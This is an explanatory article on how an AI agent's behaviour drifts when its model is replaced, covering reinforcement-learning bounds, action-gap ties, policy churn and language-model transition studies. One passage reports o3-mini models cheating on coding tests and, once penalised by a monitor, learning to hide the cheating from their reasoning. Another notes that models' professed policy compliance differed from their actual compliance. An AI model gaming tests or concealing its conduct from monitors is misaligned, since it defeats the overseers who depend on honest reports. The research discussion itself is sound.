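# How far an agent's behaviour can drift when its underlying model is replaced

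## What changes, and what should stay the same, when an agent's model is replaced?

An AI agent is a computer program that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action with the help of a model. The model may be a predictor of how the world responds to actions, a neural network trained to pick actions, or a large language model like those behind ChatGPT. Developers replace models often, because a newer one is cheaper or more capable, or because the supplier withdraws the old one. Behavioural drift is the difference between what the agent did with the old model and what it does with the new one. Much of the theory about the size of this drift comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to maximise reward. Experiments on swapped language models are more recent.

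A shop might run its customer-support agent on GPT-5, a language model it rents from OpenAI. The agent consists of a page of instructions, a file of notes on past customers, tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds, and the model, which takes all of this as input and generates the next action. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop serving GPT-5 through its standard programming interface on 11 December, and recommended GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. The shop can keep its instructions, notes and tools, and change the model's name and a few settings in its code. A different network then processes the same files. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs before they switch. This is sensible advice, but the shop still has to decide which requests are representative and how similar the outputs need to be.

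Sometimes the vendor switches the model for the customer. According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a copy of a notice to Microsoft's customers, agents built in Copilot Studio on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were due to move automatically to Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 30 May 2026. Their configurations, flows and integrations would stay the same, but responses might differ in tone, formatting or quality. Microsoft lets customers keep using a retired model for 30 days after such an upgrade. Custom versions of ChatGPT also move automatically to the closest newer model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

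*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) represents an LLM agent as a triple $(M, \Sigma, P)$. $M$ is the language model, $\Sigma$ is the persona, memory and standing rules that the operator controls, and $P$ is the task and the format of the prompts. A model transition replaces $M$ and keeps $\Sigma$ and $P$ fixed.

In practice, $\Sigma$ has usually been shaped in part by the old model. Goyal and Ray, in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), treat the memory store as part of the agent's behaviour, since after an upgrade the new model reads notes that the old model wrote. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, found that a new model tends to pick up patterns of reasoning and action from the history its predecessor left behind. So even unchanged files can make the new agent behave more like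 the old one. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model the same memory, which none of them had accumulated.

### Three things called a model

In reinforcement learning, "model" usually means a model of the world. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) uses the word for the transition probabilities and the rewards together, meaning what is likely to follow each action and how good it is. A planner searches this model for the actions with the best expected result. The model contains no instruction to act, so replacing it affects behaviour only by changing what the planner calculates. Results that compare two sets of transition probabilities, or two reward functions, apply to agents of this kind, as does most of the work on world models that describe the same world in different terms.

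A neural network can also be the policy, the rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. The network takes in a description of the situation and outputs an action, or a probability for each action, without a separate planner. Results about the distance between two networks' weights or outputs apply to this case.

In the shop's agent, the model is a language model inside a larger program. The model produces text, and the program turns some of it into actions, such as a refund, and feeds the results back to the model. The policy is then the instructions, notes, program and model together. A language model is a neural network, so the results on networks hold for it in principle. They are hard to apply because suppliers often keep the weights private and successive models may have different architectures. Most of the evidence for this case comes from experiments.

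The same network can supply an agent's rewards, serve as its world model or serve as its policy. Murphy's (2024) book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, has separate headings for language models in each of these roles. Before applying a bound to a replacement, one has to know which role the component had. Some results depend only on the actions that the old and new agents choose, so they apply in all three cases. They cover how differences build up over a long task, when agreement on tests carries over to new conditions, and how to measure drift.

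### A decision problem with three states

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The value of the policy is the total reward it can expect, where a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its size:

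$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots \,\middle|\, \text{start in } s\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

A simplified version of the shop's task has three states: *open* (a justified complaint has arrived), *informed* (the agent knows the details of the order) and *closed*. In *open*, the agent can look up the order or ask the customer about it, and either action leads to *informed*. In *informed*, it can refund, which earns a reward of 1, or decline, which earns nothing. Both actions lead to *closed*, where the agent only waits. With the old model, the agent always looks up the order and then refunds. The reward arrives one step after the start, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the value of this policy is 0.9.

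The occupancy measure records where a policy spends its time. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the relative frequency of each pair of state and action, with later visits counting for less. Chi and colleagues define it, up to notation, as

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t=s,\, a_t=a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancies add up to 1. For the old agent, looking up the order in *open* has occupancy 0.1, refunding in *informed* has 0.09, and *closed* has the remaining 0.81. Value equals the average reward under the occupancy measure divided by $1-\gamma$, an identity that *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses. Here that is 0.09 divided by 0.1, or 0.9 again.

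One can also recover the policy from the occupancy measure by dividing each entry by the total for its state, but only for states that the agent visits. Suppose there were a fourth state, *threat*, for customers who threaten to sue, and no such customer ever came. Its occupancy would be zero, so the occupancy measure would contain no information about what the agent would do there.

The three-state problem is simpler than the shop's real one because it is a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the full state. Murphy's more general agent receives only observations, uses them to update an internal state, and passes that state to the policy. A support agent is in this position, since it cannot see whether a customer is honest. Its "situation" is therefore everything it has in view, including its notes. If the language model also writes the notes, replacing the model changes both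 how the agent updates its internal state and how it acts on that state.

### Drift in decisions, in trajectories and in outcomes

One can look for drift in single decisions, in trajectories or in outcomes. Comparing single decisions means putting both agents in the same situation and comparing their actions, or the probabilities of their actions. Comparing trajectories means following each agent through a whole task and comparing the sequences of situations and actions. The occupancy measure summarises these sequences but drops the order of events. Comparing outcomes means looking only at the result, such as the total reward or whether the customer got the refund.

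In the shop example, a change at one level may not appear at another. If the agent with the new model asks the customer for the details and never looks up the order, its first decision and every trajectory change, but the value is still 0.9. If the two agents differ only in what they would do in *threat*, the policy has changed, but trajectories and outcomes stay the same as long as that situation never arises. If the new agent looks up the order as before but then declines the refund, comparing only first decisions would show no change, even though the value has dropped from 0.9 to 0.

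If two policies in the same environment give every action the same probability in every situation that can arise, their trajectories and outcomes must also have the same probabilities. The reverse does not hold, because different decisions can lead to the same outcomes. This is a good reason to state guarantees about decisions even when an operator cares only about results.

Averages hide a further kind of change. Say the old agent handles 90 of 100 complaints correctly and the new one 95. The new agent's five failures may all be negative flips, meaning complaints that the old agent got right. The accuracy score would show only the gain of five, even though five customers who used to get good service would now get bad service. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work by Echterhoff and colleagues, who train new versions of a language model to produce fewer negative flips.

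An improvement also counts as drift, because the definition compares the new agent with the old one, not with a standard of quality. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, gives examples for GPT-6 Astra, which the company rates as the most intelligent model in that family. Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would make assumptions. It can be more sensitive to instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, which developers leave for coding agents to read, and it may hand work to subordinate agents less often than a developer wants. Asking before acting is probably better in general, but it stops the work in a process that runs overnight with nobody there to answer. A stray line in an old instruction file, harmless while the previous model gave it little weight, can begin to affect what the agent does.

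What should stay the same depends on what the agent is allowed to do. For an agent that only searches for information, an operator can reasonably ask for stable outcomes and let the steps vary. For an agent that spends money or deletes files, the steps matter too, because a reward or success score may leave out side effects. An agent's statements about itself are poor evidence at any level. Kang and colleagues asked three models beforehand whether they would follow company policy under pressure. All three professed strong commitment in every run, but their actual compliance rates differed.

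Agents built on language models behave somewhat randomly, so even an unchanged agent behaves differently from one run to the next. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou repeated the same questions to the same versions of OpenAI's models and found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A difference in behaviour after the model is replaced counts as drift only if it is larger than this variation between runs.

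### Two distances between policies

Guarantees require a measure of how far apart two policies are in a given situation. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. If the old agent looks up the order with probability 0.8 and asks the customer with probability 0.2, and the new agent's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the TV is 0.1. The probability of any event that depends only on this choice can therefore change by at most ten percentage points. Equivalently, the two agents could be run on shared random numbers so that they choose the same action 90% of the time, which is the highest rate of agreement possible.

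KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, taken under the first of them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

KL divergence depends on which agent comes first. In the example, it is 0.0257 with the old agent first and 0.0282 with the new agent first. It can also be infinite when TV is tiny. If the old agent issued a refund without checking in 1 of every 100 cases and the new agent never does, the TV may be only 0.01, but the KL divergence with the old agent first is infinite.

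TV is easier to interpret, while KL divergence is often what training delivers. Developers commonly fit a probabilistic world model, for example, by minimising the KL divergence between the real transitions and the predicted ones, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe. Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

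In the example, the right-hand side is 0.113, close to the true TV of 0.1. The inequality does not guarantee that a small TV means a small KL divergence, as the infinite case shows. It also gives no information once the KL divergence exceeds 2, because the right-hand side is then above 1 and TV can never be larger than 1.

### Robust and fortunate continuity

Suppose the shop has tested both models and found no drift. It might expect this to last on either of two grounds. Continuity is robust if a stated condition on the two models guarantees it over a stated range of situations. It is fortunate if behaviour has stayed close in the situations observed, but no known condition guarantees that it will elsewhere.

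A robust claim names a distance between the models, the range of situations over which that distance is small, and a stability property that keeps small differences from growing. Together these imply a bound. The simulation lemma, which Luo and colleagues trace to Kearns and Singh in 2002, is a clear case. It concerns two world models. The distance is the sum of absolute differences between their next-state probabilities, which is twice the TV, and the range is every pair of state and action. The stability property is discounting, which makes distant steps count for less. If the distance is at most $\epsilon$ everywhere, the rewards are identical and lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then the values that the two models assign to any one policy differ by at most

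$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the bound is 0.9, on a scale where values can reach 10. It applies only to the score of a single fixed policy. A planner may still choose different actions from the two models, since two actions can be so close in value that a much smaller error reverses their order.

The condition is also hard to meet or check in practice, as Luo and colleagues note, because it involves a maximum over all pairs of state and action. They give a second version of the lemma that needs only a small average error over the data used to fit the model, but it also requires the policy in question to stay close, in every state, to the policy that collected the data. A planner with a new world model may well violate that requirement, because its new plans can lead to states where nobody compared the two models.

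Kang and colleagues give an example of fortunate continuity. When they swapped GLM-5.3-Flash for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, compliance under pressure changed by 0.7 percentage points, no more than reruns of one model could produce. They suggest that some pairs of models share enough "behavioral compatibility" for this to happen, but that term only labels the agreement and doesn't explain it. They sensibly recommend testing each new pair. The agreement may well have a cause, such as similar training data, but until someone states that cause as a condition others can check, the agreement gives no guarantee outside the 96 test items.

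The same replacement can be robust over one range of situations and fortunate beyond it. Suppose the shop could prove that the TV between its two agents is at most 0.01 on every complaint about a late parcel, so that its continuity on those complaints would be robust. In January the complaints turn to faulty goods and disputed gift cards. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations on which the shop compared the models and those the agent now meets. The proof does not cover the new complaints, so any continuity on them would be fortunate.

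## How can a tiny change in the model switch the action an agent chooses?

A planner that works from a world model or a reward model uses it to estimate how good each available action is, then takes the action with the highest estimate. A small change in the model provably causes only a limited change in these estimates. But if the top two are nearly equal, even a tiny change can reverse their order, and the agent then takes a different action.

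### From model to value

The action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, in which $s'$ is the next state:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

In the shop's three-state problem, refunding in the *informed* state has an action value of 1 and declining has a value of 0. In the *open* state, looking up the order and asking the customer both lead to *informed*, so both have an action value of 0.9. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. It is 1 in *informed* and 0 in *open*.

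Now let developers replace the reward model, leaving the transitions alone, so that no reward changes by more than $\epsilon$ for any state and action. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that no optimal action value then changes by more than $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is a standard result in dynamic programming. Let $D$ be the largest difference between an old action value and the corresponding new one. By the Bellman equation, this difference has two sources. The immediate reward contributes at most $\epsilon$. The value of the next state contributes at most $\gamma D$, because if every number in a list moves by at most $D$, the largest number in the list also moves by at most $D$. Therefore

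$$D \le \epsilon + \gamma D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, action values move by at most ten times the change in reward. No tighter bound holds in general, because adding $\epsilon$ to every reward raises every action value by exactly $10\epsilon$. But that change leaves the order of the actions the same, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change. The size of the change in values is therefore a poor guide to the change in behaviour.

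The same argument applies when the new world model has different transitions. Suppose the TV between the old and new next-state probabilities is at most $\tau$ everywhere and rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Moving that much probability from the worst next state to the best can change an action value by at most $\gamma\tau R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Substituting this for $\epsilon$ gives $D \le \gamma\tau R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. This bound is the same size as the one in the simulation lemma, but it applies to the optimal action values rather than the score of one fixed policy.

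### Why the best action jumps at a tie

In *open*, the two actions tie at 0.9. Suppose the old planner settles ties by taking the first action on its list, which is to look up the order. A new reward model gives an extra 0.001 for asking the customer, perhaps because of a quirk in its training data. The action values are now 0.900 and 0.901, so the planner asks every customer. An extra reward of one millionth would have had the same effect. As the extra reward shrinks to zero, the highest value in *open* falls smoothly to 0.9, but the planner keeps asking the customer until the extra reward is exactly zero, when it switches back to looking up the order.

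Xu applies Berge's maximum theorem to action values. When there are finitely many actions, the theorem implies that any action that is best after a small enough change in the reward was already among the best before it. But an action that tied for best can stop being best after an arbitrarily small change.

Xu shows how to construct such a change at any tie between finitely many actions. The construction starts from the old action values and raises the value of just one tied action by $\eta$. It then solves the Bellman equation backwards, subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each action value to get the rewards that would produce these values. The new rewards differ from the old ones by at most $\eta(1+\gamma)$, so they approach the old rewards as $\eta$ shrinks, but the raised action remains the only best one. A rule that picks a single best action must therefore switch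 whenever the raised action isn't the one it picked at the tie. An agent that splits its choice evenly between $m$ tied actions also changes its policy abruptly. The TV between its old and new policies in that state is $(m-1)/m$, which is 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten, however small $\eta$ is.

Xu proves that the policy is continuous in the reward wherever the best action is unique, both for that reward and for all rewards near it. If there are finitely many actions, this continuity means that a small enough change leaves the action in a given state unchanged.

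How much this matters depends on how common ties are. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, expect jumps to be sparse. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid earns a reward of $cx$, where $x$ is its horizontal position. It should go right for any positive $c$ and left for any negative $c$, so the best policy changes only at $c=0$. In the other example, the transitions change. A treadmill blocks the way to a reward of 10, and an agent slower than the treadmill can only get a reward of 1 elsewhere. Making the treadmill slightly faster matters only if its speed is almost equal to the agent's. Xu thinks ties are common in language models because several wordings are often equally good, and a reward for the correct final answer gives the same score to every route that reaches it.

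These views seem compatible because they concern different kinds of reward. An exact tie is a coincidence if the rewards for different actions are unrelated numbers, but if the reward doesn't depend on some aspect of the task, actions that differ only in that aspect will tie. The tie in *open* exists because the shop's reward doesn't depend on how the agent learns about the order. Developers who reward a language model only for its results should expect many such ties.

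Xu also looked for the effect in a trained model, using a version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 72 billion parameters that handles text and images. Xu trained it with separate reward models for safety, human values and general requests, then repeated the training with only a slight change to the safety reward model. Scores changed substantially on a range of safety and human-values tests that were unlike the training data. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also made a large difference.

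This fits the theory but is a weak test of it. Xu doesn't report how large the modification was, or whether the competing answers were close in value. Two training frameworks gave comparable results, which makes it less likely that the shifts were only noise, but repeated runs with unchanged rewards would have been a better check. Another of Xu's cases has a similar weakness. OpenAI researchers rewarded o3-mini models for passing coding tests, using a grader that couldn't detect tampering, and attempts to cheat rose to nearly 80%. In a follow-up, the researchers penalised the agent if a monitor spotted cheating in its written reasoning. The agent passed more tests honestly, but it also learned to cheat without revealing it. Xu interprets this as an abrupt switch between strategies but acknowledges that the size of the reward change is unknown. A large change could alter behaviour this much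 without any discontinuity.

Xu acknowledges that the work lacks systematic experiments to test the theory's predictions quantitatively. The theorems also concern exactly optimal policies, whereas real training only approximates these, adds noise, and covers only the situations the model happens to encounter. The mathematics of the jump is solid, but that such jumps explain the erratic behaviour of trained language models is still a plausible hypothesis.

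### How large a gap rules out a switch

To guarantee that a particular action stays the same, one needs to know how far ahead it was. Let $\delta$ be the most that any action value can change when the model is replaced, and let $a$ be the old best action in some state, ahead of every other action $b$ by more than $2\delta$. In the worst case, the value of $a$ falls by $\delta$ and the value of $b$ rises by $\delta$. Then

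$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) \ge Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) - \delta > Q_{\text{old}}(s,b) + \delta \ge Q_{\text{new}}(s,b)$$

so $a$ is still the best action. For a change in reward, $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. No switch can therefore occur in a state whose action gap exceeds

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

If two actions have values 1.00 and 0.99 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the gap is 0.01 and the threshold is $20\epsilon$, so any $\epsilon$ under 0.0005 is safe. An action value of 1.00 corresponds to an average reward of 0.1 per step, so the guarantee covers errors up to about half a percent of the average reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same two values, $\epsilon$ would have to be under 0.00005.

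Nobody can improve on this threshold without more information about the task. Suppose the two actions lead into parts of the task that never meet. The new reward model lowers every reward that follows the better action by 0.0006 and raises every reward that follows the other by the same amount. The actions' values become 0.994 and 0.996, so the agent switches to the other action.

Knowing more about the task can greatly increase the tolerance, though. If both actions lead to the same next state with the same probabilities, everything after the present step cancels out of the comparison. The gap can then change by at most $2\epsilon$, so with values of 1.00 and 0.99, any $\epsilon$ under 0.005 leaves the choice unchanged. This is ten times the general tolerance. Differences between models matter most when the actions commit the agent to different long-term courses.

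The condition applies to each state separately. In the shop's problem, the gap in *informed* is 1, so no reward change under 0.05 can switch the agent away from the refund. In *open* the gap is zero, so no positive $\epsilon$ is safe. After a replacement, the agent can therefore be certain to make the same decision where it affects the score, but still look up orders in the step before only because the new errors happened to favour that action.

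The condition is hard to check. A planner can compute the action gap from the old model, at least in a small problem, but $\epsilon$ is a maximum, like the distance in the simulation lemma, so the largest difference in a test sample may be well below it.

### Smoothing the choice with a softmax

Developers can remove the jump by making the agent choose partly at random, with better actions more likely. A softmax policy does this with the formula

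$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha}}$$

At a high temperature $\alpha$, the agent chooses almost uniformly, and at a temperature close to zero it takes the best action almost every time. This policy is optimal if the agent's objective adds $\alpha$ times the entropy of its choice to the reward at every step. Entropy measures randomness, and ranges from zero when one action is certain to $\ln n$ when all $n$ actions are equally likely. The $Q$ in the formula then includes the future entropy bonuses, but Xu shows that it still changes by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ when the reward changes by at most $\epsilon$.

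The policy now changes gradually too. The worst case is one in which some actions gain value and the rest lose it. If the gaining actions have a combined probability of $p$, the TV grows by at most $2p(1-p)/\alpha$ for each unit of change in value. This is largest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals $1/(2\alpha)$. If no action value changes by more than $\delta$, then

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \frac{\delta}{2\alpha} \le \frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

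With action values of 1.00 and 0.99 again, and a temperature of 0.1, a reward change of 0.0005 moves each value by at most 0.005, so the TV is at most 0.025. The actual TV can come close to this bound. Before the change, the agent chooses the better action with a probability of 52.5%, and this falls to 50% if the change makes the values equal. Any further change in the same direction would make a planner that always takes the best action switch completely.

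The drawback of this stability is that the agent chooses the slightly worse action 47.5% of the time, even when the model hasn't changed. That matters little here because the two actions' values differ by only 0.01. But if there were a third action with a value of 0.80, the agent would take it 6.6% of the time, and in the shop that might mean refunding someone without checking the order. Xu also warns that outputs become less decisive, and that a language model trained this way may give noticeable probability to subtly flawed text whose value is close to the best.

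There is also a limit on the reward lost over a whole task. The entropy bonus can never exceed $\alpha\ln n$ per step, so a policy that is optimal with the bonus sacrifices at most $\alpha\ln n/(1-\gamma)$ of the reward it could have earned. For two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the trade-off looks like this:

| Temperature | Probability of the better action | Bound on TV | TV if the values become equal | Most reward the randomness can cost |
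|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.069 |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | none, since 2.5 exceeds 1 | 0.50 | 0.0069 |

Dividing the temperature by ten divides the possible loss by ten and multiplies the bound on TV by ten. At 0.001 the agent is nearly deterministic, and the bound is too large to guarantee anything. The randomness also makes drift harder to detect. At a temperature of 0.1, two runs of an unchanged agent would choose differently about half the time in this situation, and an operator would have to detect a shift of 2.5 percentage points within that variation. Developers can also settle ties by penalising KL divergence from an earlier policy, as they often do when training language models.

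### Why a cheap switch can still matter

When a small change in reward switches the agent's actions, the loss under the old rewards is small. If no reward changes by more than $\epsilon$, the score of any fixed policy changes by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The new policy is at least as good as the old one under the new rewards, so under the old rewards it can be worse by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\epsilon = 0.0006$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is 0.012 for the whole task, even if the agent's action changes in every state.

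This is reassuring if the reward includes everything that people care about, but often it doesn't. Once the shop's agent has switched from looking up orders to asking customers, its value is still 0.9, but every customer with a complaint now has to type out details that the shop already has. Suppose the owner would count this nuisance as a loss of 0.2, and the two actions were tied only because the reward left it out. Then an accidental change of 0.001 in the reward model makes the outcome of each complaint 0.2 worse for the owner.

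Xu makes this point more generally. Suppose a policy is optimal for the training reward, but in some state it reaches, another action would be equally good by that measure and do better on whatever the reward leaves out. Then the policy is strictly worse than it could be for the complete reward. Xu contrasts language models with programs that play chess or Go. For those programs the route to a win hardly matters, whereas the text a language model writes is itself the product that people use. The same is true of the files an agent edits and the messages it writes to customers. Two edits may pass the same tests, but one may leave the code much harder to maintain.

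Fu and colleagues, whose results Xu reproduces, provide some evidence that the way a model does a task suffers when the reward doesn't depend on it. They trained several Qwen models with rewards for reasoning, then gave them maths problems with constraints on things like format, length or language. The 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of its answers that met every constraint fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. A full course of training is not a tiny change in reward, so this doesn't demonstrate a sudden switch between tied actions. It does show that a model can score better while doing worse at something users explicitly asked for.

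Developers can also exploit this sensitivity. Xu describes an experiment in which Aggarwal and Welleck gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 for each token (a short piece of text) its reasoning ran over or under a requested length. The model learned to keep to the requested length and still solved problems well. Xu treats the penalty as a tie-breaker between equally correct answers, but it is small only per token. Missing the requested length by a thousand tokens lowers the reward by 0.3.

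### Policy churn during training

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) measured how often the best action switches in practice. They studied deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn to play Atari games by estimating the value of each joystick action from the screen and choosing the action with the highest estimate. Training adjusts the network in a long series of small updates. In a typical run, a single update on a batch of only 32 examples changed the action the network rated best in about 10% of situations from the agent's recent play.

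The speed of this change surprised practitioners. Schaul and colleagues had asked over 50 of them, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take for the best action to change in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000. At the actual rate of 10% of states per update, the best action in each state switches about a million times on average over the ten million updates of a full training run.

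Many of these switches had little effect on the score. Late in training, when performance had levelled off, about 5% of best actions still changed with every update, even in Pong, where play was arguably already optimal. Only a minority of switches were between actions with identical effects, such as joystick moves that do nothing in a particular game, and adding redundant actions made little difference to the rate.

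Advantage Learning, a training method that artificially lowers the values of all but the best action, widened the action gaps and substantially reduced churn. This agrees with the gap condition, though the method also changes the learning process in other ways. Holding the training data fixed had little effect on churn. Freezing most of the network, so that only a linear function was still learning, reduced churn the most. In a deep network, an update on a few examples also changes the outputs for many others, and where gaps are small, this is enough to reorder the actions.

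Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, argue that churn causes more churn. An update unintentionally changes the values of situations outside the batch, which changes the best actions there and so distorts the targets for the next update. To reduce this, they draw a second batch at each update and penalise the network for changing its outputs on that batch. In a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, this greatly reduced both the unintended changes in value and the switches of best action. Scores improved in most of the games and simulated robot tasks they tried. In one maze task, however, penalising changes in the policy lowered the average score from 30.3 to 26.7, although that difference is within the margin of error.

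Schaul and colleagues found that churn can be useful, because an agent whose preferred action keeps changing tries more things. When they removed both churn and deliberate random moves from the agent's play, performance collapsed in most games. But in another experiment, they refreshed the network that chose the actions only about once every 1,000 updates, and this preserved most of the benefit for exploration. DQN therefore seems to produce far more churn than it needs, so that some could be removed without harm.

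The problem persists in newer work. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes how PPO, a popular algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, failed in a maze of four rooms. The paper attributes the failure to value churn, which led the network to overestimate the value of one corner of the maze. PPO explored that corner too much, and its policy there was still weak at the end of training. A variant that evaluates a fixed policy for longer before changing it reached the optimal policy, updating its target policy only 40 times in 195 rounds.

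## Over a long task, do small differences die out or grow?

The gap condition concerns one decision at a time, but a coding agent may make hundreds per job. Each decision affects what the agent sees next, so a small early difference can lead the new agent into situations that the old one never met. The difference can also vanish if the environment brings both agents back to the same situation. If a bound ignores the environment, it has to cover the worst case, and over a few hundred steps it often guarantees nothing. Bounds that account for how the environment responds can hold for a task of any length, but their conditions are harder to check.

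### How soon two runs part

Suppose the TV between the two agents' action probabilities is at most $\epsilon$ in every situation. If both agents run on shared random numbers, then in any one situation they choose the same action with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$. Let the environment use shared random numbers too, so that the same action in the same situation has the same result. Both runs start in the same situation, and they stay together for as long as the agents keep agreeing. The probability that they have parted by step $t$ is therefore at most

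$$1-(1-\epsilon)^t$$

This bound also applies to the total variation distance between the two agents' distributions over whole runs, so the probability of any outcome can't change by more than this. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 9.6% after 10 steps, 63% after 100 and 99.3% after 500. Keeping it below 5% for 100 steps requires an $\epsilon$ of about 0.0005, or one differing decision in 2,000.

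Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, apply this reasoning to the states that one policy reaches in two different world models. They track the overlap, which is the probability that the two distributions share and equals 1 minus their TV. If the next-state probabilities differ by a TV of at most $\epsilon$, each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the overlap. Adding up the TV of every step instead gives a valid bound of $t\epsilon$ after $t$ steps, but with $\epsilon = 0.01$ this bound reaches 100% after 100 steps and then keeps growing, even though TV cannot exceed 100%.

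Runs that have diverged may still reach the same state later. In the shop example, one agent asks the customer and the other looks up the order, and both end up in *informed*. The overlap argument treats such runs as permanently separate because it uses no information about where the actions lead.

### KL divergence over a long text

For a language model, every token is a decision. KL divergence is convenient here because it adds up exactly. If $P$ and $Q$ are the old and new models' distributions over whole texts, the chain rule is

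$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot|x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot|x_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The probability of a text is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If an agent also receives results from tools, their probabilities are the same under both models and cancel, so only the tokens that the model writes count.

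Suppose the KL divergence between the models averages 0.001 nats per token (nats are the unit when the logarithm is natural). Over 500 tokens this adds up to 0.5 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance (TV) is at most 0.5. At 2,000 tokens the total is 2 nats and Pinsker's bound is 1, which is uninformative because TV can never exceed 1. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality gives a bound of 0.93 at that length, which is hardly more useful. For an agent that writes 100,000 tokens in a job, the average would have to be 0.000005 nats per token for Pinsker's bound to be 0.5.

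Adding the per-token KL divergences before converting to TV gives a tighter bound, which grows only with the square root of the length. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each token separately gives a TV of up to 0.022 per token, and the overlap argument then allows the probability that the texts diverge to get close to 1 within 500 tokens.

The average in the chain rule is over texts that the old model writes. Developers can therefore estimate it from that model's saved transcripts, if they can get token probabilities from both models. The estimate applies to tasks like those in the transcripts.

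### The simulation lemma and its tight version

The simulation lemma can also allow for a difference in rewards. If these lie between 0 and 1, the values that two world models assign to the same policy differ by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in reward and $\epsilon_T$ the largest difference in next-state probabilities, again measured as twice the TV. Luo and colleagues call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. The effect of transition errors grows with the square of this horizon, while the effect of reward errors grows only linearly.

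With $\gamma = 0.99$, identical rewards and $\epsilon_T = 0.02$, the lemma allows a difference of 99. No value can exceed 100, so this is almost no guarantee. Lobel and Parr prove that the difference is in fact at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

which is 49.75 in this case. The usual proof of the lemma assumes that another 1% of the probability can go astray at every step, as if none had done so before, and eventually this amounts to more than all of it. By the overlap argument, at least $0.99^t$ of the probability is still in the right place after $t$ steps, so the expected reward at step $t$ has changed by at most $1-0.99^t$. Discounting these changes and adding them up gives 49.75.

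| $\gamma$ | $\epsilon_T$ | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 100 | 99 | 49.75 |
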